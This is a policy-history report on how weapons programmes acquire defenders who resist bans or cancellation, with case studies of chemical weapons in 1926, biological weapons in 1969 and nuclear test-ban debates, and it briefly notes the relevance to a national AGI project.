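# Do state technology programmes create interests that later block restraint? Weapons laboratories, missile defence and a national AGI project

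## How a government programme acquires defenders

Governments set up large technology programmes, usually for military purposes, and the programmes then employ people, pay contractors and bring money to particular towns. Political scientists have argued for decades about what happens when a government later wants to stop. In this report, restraint means any decision to ban, cap, pause or cancel a technology or the programme that builds it. A programme's constituency is the agency staff, laboratories, contractors and workers with a stake in its continuation, along with their communities and the legislators who represent them. The question is whether constituencies block restraint, how they do it, and how much they matter compared with everything else that keeps a weapon in production. Most of the evidence comes from American and Soviet weapons. It is now also relevant to proposals for a national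 project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

The best-known statement of the worry is President Dwight Eisenhower's televised farewell address of 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a permanent one, that three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and that the country spent more each year on military security than all its corporations earned in net income. In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he warns that the "military-industrial complex", his name for an immense military establishment joined to a large arms industry, might gain unwarranted influence "whether sought or unsought". He also gives a less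 famous warning about research, which had become so costly that the federal government paid for a growing share of it. He feared that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

The phrase "sought or unsought" is important because it means the industry could gain influence without anyone plotting to. In the same speech, Eisenhower said that the country had an imperative need for the arms industry and confessed to disappointment about disarmament, but he did not blame the industry for that disappointment. He was well placed to suggest why restraint might fail, but he offered a hypothesis without testing it.

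### Small groups with a lot at stake

The political scientist James Kurth counted 24 major military or military-related aerospace systems of the 1960s and 1970s, and told Congress that most of them cost at least $3 billion each (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Defense Industrial Base*, 1977). If 100 million taxpayers (a round number, for illustration) share a $3 billion bill, each pays $30. A taxpayer whose letter raises the chance of cancellation by one in a million can expect to save a small fraction of a cent, while a contractor whose lobbying raises the chance of keeping the order by one percentage point can expect $30 million more in sales. Such a programme has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so only the few who gain a lot from it have a reason to organise.

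The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group whose members all want the same thing may do nothing to get it, since each member enjoys the result whether or not they help, and no single contribution makes a visible difference. The political scientist Ostrom quotes the exceptions Olson allowed, which are groups that are quite small and groups in which coercion or some other special device makes members contribute. Before Olson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, scholars commonly thought of policy as roughly the sum of the pressures from every interested group, weighted by numbers and strength of feeling. On that view, a hundred million taxpayers should easily outweigh one contractor.

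Ten thousand workers at an aircraft plant are also a large group, and in principle they face the same difficulty in organising. But a company, union or agency that already exists for other reasons can lobby for them at little extra cost. A programme creates or enlarges such organisations as a by-product of its work, but does nothing comparable for the people who would gain from restraint.

Still, Olson described only a tendency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that large groups do act together fairly often. When citizens vote on whether everyone should pay for something, nobody can free ride on the result. Public opposition to a programme can therefore succeed through an election or a mass movement even if scattered letters have failed.

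### Agencies, contractors and committees

A government agency has a stake in its programme even where no contractor is involved. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) compares three ways of explaining what governments do. The first treats a government as a single person who picks the best means to an end. The second treats its actions as the routines of large organisations, which leaders can only nudge. The third, which Allison called bureaucratic politics, treats a state's decision as the outcome of bargaining among officials and agencies, each with its own mission and budget to defend. *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2006) applies this idea to American national security and opens with a puzzle about the 1967 decision on missile defence. According to the publisher's summary, a move that looks like a deliberate signal to another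 country may really be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the same government.

*Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, a university handout on Allison's theory, says that most organisations define their health as growth in budget, manpower and territory. By that measure a ban harms an agency even if it makes the country safer, so the agency has a reason to resist it. The handout adds that leaders can redirect an agency, but they have to work on its personnel, rewards, information and budget over a long time, and most leaders leave too soon.

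*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of all three of Allison's models, including bureaucratic politics, and concluded that each needed substantial reformulation. Agencies also compete with one another, so money from one service's cancelled weapon can go to another service, and an agency might welcome restraint that falls on a rival. Investigators can use the bureaucratic politics model to decide where to look, but they can predict a fight with more confidence than its outcome.

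Contractors and legislators come to defend a programme because they and the agency running it can each supply something another wants. The agency awards contracts and wants money. The contractor offers jobs and wants orders. Members of the congressional committee that oversees the agency can supply the money, and they want work for their constituents. Taxpayers have no part in this exchange. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that students of Congress call such panels "constituency committees", and argues that prime contractors (the companies that hold the main contract) spread subcontracts around to widen a weapon's political support. It is easy to see where subcontracts go but harder to establish why, because a company may also buy a part in Ohio because the best supplier is there. Cato also has its own interest in the less flattering explanation.

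A programme can acquire these defenders without a unified military-industrial complex. *The Many Lines of Defense* describes weapons buying as a shifting balance among companies, military services and legislators, and rejects the view that either strategic need or a unified complex determines everything. *The American Warfare State* describes the permanent arms industry as a by-product of institutions that each pursued separate goals, which fits Eisenhower's warning that the complex's influence could be "unsought". Because their goals differ, these groups can also come into conflict, and a programme is presumably most vulnerable when they do.

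The last mechanism is control of information. Presidents and legislators need technical advice to judge whether a weapon works, what it will cost and whether the country could manage without it, and the people who know most often work for the programme being judged. At the 1977 hearings before the Joint Committee on Defense Production, Thomas Jones, the head of the aircraft maker Northrop, said that the government often based its budgets on planning estimates from industry, and that without binding contracts nobody held industry to them. Jones had an interest in saying this, since Northrop prided itself on fixed-price work, but he was also describing his own trade. A company that wants a programme to start has good reason to estimate low. The same problem arises later, when officials must decide whether stopping a programme would be safe.

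### The follow-on contract

In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, Kurth (1972) described a pattern he called the follow-on imperative. He presented an updated version to Congress in 1977. He listed nine major aerospace production lines. When one of them was about to finish a big contract, the government gave it a new one, usually within a year, and ordinarily for a technically better product with a similar structure. A new aircraft took about three years to develop, so the award normally came about three years before the old production run was due to end. For missiles the gap was about two years. Lockheed's missile division, for example, went from Polaris to Poseidon to Trident, three generations of submarine-launched missile. Kurth thought the imperative could explain 15 of the 17 major contracts awarded between 1960 and 1977.

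His explanation did not depend on corruption. Only three companies were likely to build a large bomber, so Pentagon officials saw each production line as a national resource and thought it reckless to let one close. The company's managers, bankers, engineers and workers agreed. Following one product with a similar one disrupted the line least. Six of the nine lines were also in California, Texas and New York, which have a large influence on presidential elections.

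Jacques Gansler, a defence-industry analyst who testified at the same hearing, accepted the pattern but disputed the cause. He argued that a company with an empty factory puts its best people on the next bid and offers an attractive price, so it wins without officials favouring it out of sympathy. As a counter-example, he said the Pentagon had just ordered about 300 helicopters from a firm that already had a line for over 1,000 similar ones, although a rival, Vertol, badly needed the work. Kurth replied with three cases in which higher officials overruled a technical selection board that had preferred another company: the F-111 fighter-bomber, the C-5A transport and the Apollo spacecraft. He said the board chose Boeing for the C-5A, but Lockheed got the award because it needed the contract.

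Those three cases are better evidence than the 15 out of 17, which depends on some generous matching. Kurth counted Grumman's F-14 fighter as a follow-on to its subcontract for the rear fuselage of another company's aircraft. He counted the B-1 bomber as a "delayed" follow-on to the B-70, though his table shows six years between the end of one and the start of the other. He also conceded that a contract can fit the pattern and still be justified, and gave Trident as his example. Later, in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth, 1984), he acknowledged that his theory did not easily fit the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, for which strategic and bureaucratic reasons seemed more plausible. He concluded that no single theory explained weapons buying.

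The follow-on pattern can both hinder restraint and help it. It creates pressure for a next weapon whether or not anyone needs one. In 1977 Kurth predicted enormous pressure to give Boeing either a new land-based missile or a cruise missile once its current missile programme ended. But Rockwell had just lost production of the B-1, and the space shuttle made up part of the loss, so a company can lose a weapon contract without losing its factory. If the constituency wants work, a government might win its consent by giving it other work, known as a side payment. That work probably has to be similar to the old work, though. General Dynamics tried airliners and, by Kurth's account, lost so much money that it needed the F-111 contract to avoid bankruptcy.

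### Other reasons a programme survives

All of these mechanisms could be present in a case without determining the outcome. The most serious rival explanation is that the threat was real. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argues that the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 made a permanent arms industry more or less unavoidable for a country that meant to contain Soviet power. The effects of threat and constituency are also hard to separate, because a frightened country buys more weapons and those purchases create jobs. An observer who later finds many jobs and little restraint cannot tell from that alone whether the threat or the jobs prevented restraint. Cases where the threat changed before the jobs did can help separate the two.

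Ideology is another possible explanation. Some legislators vote for nearly every weapon because they believe in military strength, including weapons that no one in their district builds. The public may also favour a programme, and legislators who defend it are then doing what voters elected them to do, though this is hard to distinguish from constituency interest in a town where half the voters work at the plant. The weapon may also be good, as Gansler would say of many that Kurth listed. Finally, arms control usually requires another government's consent. If that government refuses to sign or to allow inspection, the agreement fails regardless of what the laboratories at home were lobbying for.

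### Four questions for any case

Blaming a constituency for the failure of restraint requires answering four questions, and the later ones are much harder.

1. Did the programme create a group with a stake in its continuation?
2. Did the group act against restraint?
3. Did decision-makers respond to it?
4. Would the outcome have differed without it?

Payrolls and contract records settle the first question. Letters, testimony and lobbying records bear on the second, but they can miss a group's influence, because officials who expect a fight may never propose restraint. The third requires evidence of what moved the people who decided, such as minutes, memoirs or a concession that matches a demand. The fourth concerns something that did not happen, so the best available evidence is a comparison, for example between similar programmes with weak and strong constituencies, or between legislators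 who hold the same views but have different contracts in their districts.

The C-5A is only partial evidence that such interests block restraint. Lockheed's Georgia plant had a stake in the contract, and senior officials, if Kurth is right about their reasons, responded to the company's need. Without that need, Boeing would probably have built the aircraft instead. Lockheed's need therefore affected which company got the money, but it doesn't show that a contractor's interest kept the government from forgoing the aircraft altogether.

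Studying only the programmes that survived can make defenders look more effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government starts 100 programmes, every one acquires a constituency, and 70 of them end within twenty years. Someone who studies the 30 survivors will find energetic defenders in each and conclude that defenders save programmes, even though the 70 that ended had defenders too. That person lacks the base rate, which is the share of all programmes of a given kind that end.

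Kurth's own sample has this flaw. He chose his production lines mostly because their owners were receiving $1 billion or more a year in contracts, so he chose winners. Fairchild is not among them. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, recounts how Fairchild repeatedly tried and failed to get a follow-on transport of its own design. It says that Martin, which was the board's choice for Apollo, came even closer to going out of business.

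Many of the winners did not last either. In 1993 William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, told defence executives over dinner that demand after the Cold War would not keep all of them in business. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, larger rivals then absorbed dozens of companies, including McDonnell Douglas, which had owned two of Kurth's nine lines. The dinner's importance is disputed, and *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) calls the familiar account a myth, but the companies did disappear, and they did so when the threat had shrunk. This is some evidence that threat matters more than constituency, although a merged company can keep the old factories and the old legislators' interest in them.

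A programme can also survive at a much smaller size than planned. *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral*, published by the Stimson Center, reports that the military planned 132 B-2 bombers and got 21, planned 750 F-22 fighters and got 187, and planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers and got three. It attributes the shortfall to rising unit costs. A study that classifies the B-2 simply as a programme that survived, or as one that restraint defeated, therefore leaves out most of what happened to it.

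## Chemical weapons in 1926 and biological weapons in 1969

Comparing similar programmes can help show whether a constituency changed an outcome, and the US Army ran two that were roughly similar. In 1926, its Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) helped to defeat a treaty against the use of poison gas. In 1969, the Army's biological weapons programme, which the CWS had built up during the Second World War, lost everything except defensive research. The biological programme had a much larger budget but faced much harsher restraint, the opposite of what we would expect if bigger programmes were harder to stop.

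### How Amos Fries kept his service

The War Department set up the Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) in 1918 to handle research, production and supply for gas warfare. By the Armistice its Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day. After the war there was little need for most of this work, and the rest of the Army had never much liked the new service. General Amos Fries, who had organised American gas troops in France, set out to save it. He gave speeches and wrote articles that, according to the online history *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, sensationalised the danger of disbanding it. He also got the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society to argue for it. Congress made the CWS a permanent branch of the Army in 1920. Fries then ran it for nine years and, by the U.S. Army's account, defeated serious attempts to abolish its combat mission.

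Fries's Chemical Warfare Service had a small budget, averaging about $1.2 million a year from the late 1920s to the early 1930s. Its strength came from former members and outside supporters. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in it during the war, and it had supporters in Congress, in the chemical industry and among veterans. It also had a monthly magazine, whose January 1925 issue carried an article on relations with industry and news of reserve officers' units, under a motto from Fries about bringing permanent peace "by making war intolerable" (Chemical Warfare School, 1925). Fries also looked for peacetime work for the service, such as work on insecticides, and liked to say that he was really running a chemical peace service.

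### The same ban, before the Senate twice

None of this helped him in 1922, when the Senate voted 72 to 0 to approve a treaty that forbade the use of poison gas. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan had signed it at the Washington naval conference. Only James Wadsworth, chairman of the Senate's military affairs committee, spoke against it. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, as *Primary Documents* explains.

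Diplomats tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them, and had no inspections. The CWS could have kept its laboratories under the protocol, but its supporters still had reason to worry. Frederick Brown, who wrote a history of restraints on chemical warfare, thought that a service forbidden to use gas would find it almost impossible to get money to prepare for gas warfare.

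Opposition began within weeks. According to an August 1925 press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, over a thousand members of the American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles and declared the ban "a menace to humanity", saying it would replace a humane method of attack with the old butchery. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, also opposed ratification. The online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure* calls the veterans' involvement the most surprising part of the campaign, since many of them had lived through gas attacks. The Legion had no laboratory to protect, and its legislative committee appealed to its members' experience of the war. British Army figures, widely cited then and contested now, suggested that only 3 per cent of gas casualties died. Some defenders of the CWS therefore probably believed what they said about gas, even if they also stood to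 gain.

President Calvin Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926, and the Senate began its debate in December, almost 18 months after the signing. By then the chemical society had lobbied every senator. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met its representatives in November but failed to get a compromise. Only five senators spoke on the floor, and William Borah, who was managing the Protocol, was the only one who supported it. Senator Ransdell of Louisiana openly took up the chemical society's case. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators voting, so 33 opponents could have blocked it in a full Senate of 96. The State Department saw that it would lose and withdrew the Protocol without a vote.

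NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, blames strong lobbying by the CWS and the chemical industry for the lack of a vote. There is good evidence that the lobby acted and that senators listened. Whether it decided the outcome is less clear, because the CWS had also opposed approval in 1922, when no senator voted its way. The historian Daniel Jones has written of a "lesson of 1922". Part of it was timing, since the Senate gave its approval only seven weeks after the signing, which left opponents little chance to organise. The other part was public opinion, which a national poll by the American delegation had found to be on its side. NTI adds that a senator had sat on the delegation.

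Coolidge's government did none of this in 1926. It let a year and a half pass. It never secured the backing of the War Department and the Navy, although both were inclined to support the treaty, so senators got their military advice from Wadsworth and the CWS. Coolidge didn't mention the Protocol in his annual message, days before the debate. Some senators also had objections unrelated to any laboratory, such as the lack of enforcement. The Protocol was open to every country, whereas the 1922 treaty had covered five recent allies. The lobby's opposition was probably necessary for the defeat, since it's hard to see who else would have organised a third of the Senate, but the administration did little to counter it.

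The victory achieved less than Fries might have hoped. American presidents abided by the Protocol anyway, according to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, and by 1934 the CWS budget had fallen to $800,000. No president asked the Senate to ratify again until Richard Nixon. By September 1970 the American Chemical Society had reversed its position and supported ratification, but ratification took more than four more years. The obstacle by then was Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. Nixon's administration held that the Protocol covered neither, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him in July 1970 that this was the most complex issue in the submission. In December 1974 President Gerald Ford's administration brought the Senate a revised policy, which the American Chemical Society called reasonable and generally acceptable,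 and Ford signed the ratification the following month. The coalition of 1926 can explain the lost vote but not the delay of almost fifty years. For much of that time, presidents had their own Cold War reasons to leave the treaty alone.

### The review of 1969

By 1969 the biological weapons programme had its research headquarters at Fort Detrick in Maryland and its production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises declassified records showing that research and development cost about $20 million a year and that the stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax. Even allowing for prices, which had roughly doubled since the 1920s, research alone cost several times what the whole CWS had spent under Fries. The programme was also making technical progress. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues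 in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, says that Nixon ended it just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years.

Most of the public anger at the time was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and the press and public blamed nerve gas. The next year the Army planned to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Congressional critics stopped the shipment after a public outcry, as Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported.

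Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Morton Halperin, a member of Kissinger's staff who later co-wrote *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, backed the idea, and the Nixon administration ordered the study on 28 May. The National Security Council's minutes for 30 October, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and the White House science office, among others. Fort Detrick had no separate representative, so anyone who spoke for it would have been from Defense or the Joint Chiefs.

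Scientists outside the programme had better access to the White House. A panel of the President's science advisers had already recommended giving up offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks, and Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged this again in October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Kissinger studies that described the weapons as risky and of little use. Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against them, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Organised chemists had been the weapons programme's most useful allies in 1926, but by 1969 many scientists opposed such programmes.

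The services argued that the United States had to match Soviet capabilities, an argument that Nixon "rebuffed", according to Time's *Banning the Germs*. The Defense Department also delivered its part of the study late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The delay may have been a way to resist the review, but it may equally have come from disagreement within the department, since Laird had asked for the views of all its interested parts. By mid-November, Laird wanted to keep only defensive work and enough research to guard against technological surprise.

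*The Ban on Biological Weapons*, an Army major's thesis (Ramsden, 1971), cites Laird's admission that he had to overcome opposition from the military chiefs. The Nixon Foundation leaves this out of its friendlier account, in which the National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed". On 25 November 1969, a week after the Council met, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the Defense Department to dispose of its stocks. Ramsden found no publicised military opposition after that, and 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising the decision. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins (poisons that living organisms produce), although the chiefs wanted to keep the option of making and storing them.

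Ramsden argues that the Chiefs did not fight harder because the weapons had little military value to them. The Council judged biological weapons unsuitable for retaliation, which had been the official reason for having them, and their effects were hard to predict or control. Even among the toxins, the Chiefs thought that only one, an incapacitant, deserved further research. Ramsden ranked these military problems above public pressure as the final reason for the ban. He had little access to classified records and relied partly on officials' later accounts, and officials may have preferred to present the ban as a military judgement rather than a concession to protest. But Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation even though the dead sheep and the gas trains had turned people against them, which supports Ramsden's argument. Military value largely determined which weapons the government gave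 up, although public anger seems to have forced the review.

Laird made the loss of the biological programme easier to accept by separating it from the chemical one. He objected to the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it grouped different things together, and the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records Nixon's decision, ended the use of the term in its first paragraph. Officers who cared most about chemical weapons, or about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, could then give up the biological programme and keep those.

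### What happened to Fort Detrick

In July 1970 Laird set out plans to cut spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand the Army's biological laboratories at Detrick and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Detrick became a centre for cancer research, but some of its staff stayed on for the remaining defensive work. According to the book *Germs*, one of them was Bill Patrick, who had spent two decades there turning germs into weapons and had risen to head product development.

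Cancer research probably didn't win anyone's consent, although it looks like a side payment. Laird's plan came more than seven months after the announcement, when the Chiefs had already lost. The defensive programme is more likely to have won consent, because Nixon's original decision included it. It preserved half the research funding and even allowed whatever offensive work defence required.

The CIA also evaded Nixon's order without needing to have it publicly overturned. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the agency, which had worked closely with Detrick for years, had kept a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

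### Weighing the differences

In these two cases, a programme's budget was a poor guide to the strength of its outside support. The Chemical Warfare Service was small but had organised friends who could write to senators under their own names. Fort Detrick had research contracts with universities and private companies, but Wampler mentions no campaign by any of them. Secrecy is a likely reason, since Fries could publish a magazine and lecture chemists about his work, while Detrick's staff could hardly describe theirs. Secrecy also hampered critics, and it did not stop the Joint Chiefs from arguing inside the government, so it probably left the programme dependent on its superiors.

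Those superiors mattered a great deal. Low military value doesn't fully explain the difference, because much of the military was sceptical of gas in the 1920s too. In 1926 Borah quoted General John Pershing's call to abolish chemical warfare, but he had no backing from the War Department or the Navy to put before the Senate. In 1969 the Secretary of Defense had started the review himself and wanted the weapons gone. Public dislike of the weapons doesn't distinguish the cases very well either, since most Americans seem to have disliked gas in 1926, though without much urgency. In 1969 Congress was already acting. On 19 November, six days before his announcement, Nixon signed a military procurement act with a section restricting the transport, testing and disposal of these weapons, which the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists among the laws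 in force.

The clearest difference is that Coolidge needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, while Nixon could end a weapons programme by his own order. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union, which went on to expand its own biological programme in secret. When he sought the Senate's consent to the Protocol, he met the same difficulty as Coolidge and left office without a ratification, even though the chemists now supported him. Nixon's order was also easier to undo than a treaty. Until the United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, another president could have restarted the programme if Congress had been willing to fund it.

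## The weapons laboratories against a nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1980

The physicists who designed American nuclear weapons put their case against a test ban to the president in person in 1957 and again in 1978, whereas Fort Detrick had no seat of its own in the review that ended its weapons work. The physicists worked at two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, which the University of California managed for the federal government. A test ban threatened the laboratories more directly than most arms control did, because exploding a new design was the only sure way to find out whether it worked. Presidents obtained a pause in testing and then a treaty that left underground tests legal, but never a complete ban. Leading people at the laboratories and others in the government resisted each time.

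### The clean bomb

By 1957 fallout from atmospheric tests was causing worldwide alarm. Most of the radioactive debris came from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also draws energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, which leaves much less debris, so a bomb that relied almost entirely on fusion would be comparatively "clean". On 24 June that year, Ernest Lawrence, the founder of Livermore, and two of its physicists, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, met Eisenhower. According to *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban* (DeWitt, 1983), they told him that the Soviet Union could test in secret and that the United States should keep testing in order to develop clean bombs. They expected to have these within seven years, for battlefield use in Europe.

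Eisenhower was impressed. Two days later he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. According to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the endnotes to that chapter of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, he had ended the 40-minute meeting by wondering whether to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this was a bad idea. Sharing would have exposed design secrets, but Teller's reaction slightly weakens the case that his main concern was to spare civilians from fallout.

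People inside the programme already knew of serious problems with clean bombs. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned before the meeting that making a bomb cleaner meant giving up explosive power, but Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ignored him. The clean designs that the laboratories prepared for the 1958 test series weighed six tons and more than eight tons, too much for the missiles then planned. Even a pure fusion bomb would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. The lightweight missile warhead that Livermore was developing at the same time got most of its energy from fission, so it was dirtier than existing bombs. DeWitt pointed out 26 years later that the clean bombs had never arrived.

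The visit did not settle the matter for Eisenhower. In May he had asked Strauss whether weapons work might have reached the stage of "overrefining", according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957). His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, who also heard the scientists' appeal, wrote urging him not to change his position on a test ban. That autumn, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the physicist Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that Soviet hydrogen bombs had a defect that only further tests could fix, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. Eisenhower also enlarged his science advisory committee, which gave him experts who did not report to the AEC. By the spring of 1958 the committee had concluded that a halt to testing would keep the United States ahead for a few years.

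Those advisers still postponed their recommendation because they thought the AEC and the Pentagon would not approve a halt before the 1958 series. Teller, meanwhile, worried that Eisenhower might cancel the series before Livermore could test its missile warhead, and asked Mills's widow to write to the president in favour of the tests.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March that it was stopping its tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (equivalent to five thousand tons of TNT). On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that all three nuclear powers held last-minute tests before stopping. According to the physicist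 Hans Bethe, Lawrence, who was with the American delegation in Geneva, surprised his colleagues by being willing to accept a ban. The clean-bomb argument may have helped to delay the halt by about a year and make room for one large test series, although Strauss and the Pentagon wanted those tests anyway.

### What the Joint Chiefs received in 1963

Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 by resuming tests during the Berlin crisis. President John F. Kennedy resumed American tests within weeks but continued to seek a complete ban. The main obstacle was inspection. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. They usually asked for 20 visits a year in the early 1960s and for seven by April 1963. Khrushchev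 offered two or three. Kennedy would have accepted six or even five, but the Soviet negotiators would not raise their offer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to a history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the negotiators left out underground tests because they could make no further progress on them.

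The laboratories had helped to make inspection so contentious. Their studies suggested that an explosion in a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling. By one estimate, a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. DeWitt, drawing on the memoir of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, gives the laboratories rather too much credit in concluding that they "prevailed" in 1963. Khrushchev had his own reasons for hating the idea of foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had also been demanding an ironclad system. The decoupling studies gave these sceptics a technical argument and probably raised the minimum number of inspections that an American president could safely accept.

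Kennedy then needed the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" would keep the United States ahead. They agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories, with enough research to attract and keep good scientists
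- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if necessary
- better means of detecting Soviet violations

Kennedy accepted the conditions. The first two guaranteed work and staff for Los Alamos and Livermore, so the deal was a side payment to the laboratories, even though the Chiefs had negotiated it. It won the Chiefs' consent, but Teller continued to attack the treaty. It also committed the government to continued underground testing, which a complete ban would have to end.

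Testing continued at a steady rate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) records 297 announced American tests between August 1963 and August 1977, or about 21 a year, and 124 seismic signals that American officials presumed to be Soviet tests, which brings the total to about 30 a year. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year, and more than 200 by the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962. Testing was much slower than in the burst that followed the moratorium, but it may not have been far below the pace of the 1950s, because the later figures omit unannounced American tests and undetected Soviet ones. The treaty did a great deal for public health, but it also removed the fallout that had made people protest, and underground testing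 became routine.

Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon did little to change this. Under Johnson, the Pentagon opposed a complete ban because it would hinder work on missiles with several warheads, and the AEC opposed even a limit on the size of underground tests. In 1974 Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

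### The directors' case

President Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 determined to end all nuclear testing. In September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the laboratories' directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore. The hearing was formally about the 150-kiloton treaty, but Senator Claiborne Pell asked about a complete ban. In April, both directors had written to a congressman about such a ban.

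The laboratory directors' best argument was that a test ban would weaken the expertise needed to maintain warheads. Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, but a warhead packs chemically reactive materials into a small space, and they corrode. The directors expected warheads to last about 20 years before they needed new parts. Batzel wrote that technicians could in theory rebuild an old weapon exactly as it was, but in practice a supplier stops making a material, safety rules change, or somebody has to save money, and the rebuilt weapon is slightly different. Scientists often judged without a nuclear test that such a change was harmless. Batzel thought they could do so with confidence only because they were constantly testing similar devices and discovering their own mistakes. If testing stopped, he warned, the best scientists would leave, especially the younger ones, and those who stayed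 would gradually lose their competence and eventually be unable to recognise that they had lost it.

The argument was stronger if only one side lost its skills. Agnew told the committee that a country could test at about five kilotons or less with almost no risk of detection. He was sure that the United States would obey a ban strictly. The Soviet Union might cheat, or might order its weapons scientists to stay in their jobs. Either way, after some years it would trust its weapons more than the Americans trusted theirs.

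Agnew expected that the laboratories could maintain the stockpile as it was for at least ten years if they had ample money, unrestricted materials and adequate non-nuclear testing. Both directors also went beyond technical advice. Agnew opposed any further limit on testing until the Soviet Union agreed to real cuts in its missiles and conventional forces, and Batzel said much the same. That was a respectable view of how to bargain with Moscow, but their expertise in warheads gave them no special authority on the question.

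Pell asked Agnew and Batzel what a ban would do to their laboratories' workload. Agnew replied that less than half of Los Alamos worked on weapons, and that at most about a third of that work was directly connected with specific tests. By his figures, a ban would have removed perhaps a sixth of the laboratory's work, and he quickly added that closer inspection of old weapons might replace it. Batzel thought that 60 to 80 per cent of Livermore's existing effort would have to continue even without tests. Both men expected the government to keep paying for weapons work under a ban, and their answers do not suggest that either feared for his laboratory's survival in the short run. They said they would lose the ability to design new weapons and to be sure of the old ones.

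### Dissent among the designers

In August 1978 three men with as much standing as the laboratory directors wrote to Carter disagreeing with them. Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, J. Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for 26, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. They said that inspection and repair could keep the existing stockpile working without nuclear explosions. They wrote that it had been "rare to the point of non-existence" for a problem found by inspection to need a nuclear test to solve it.

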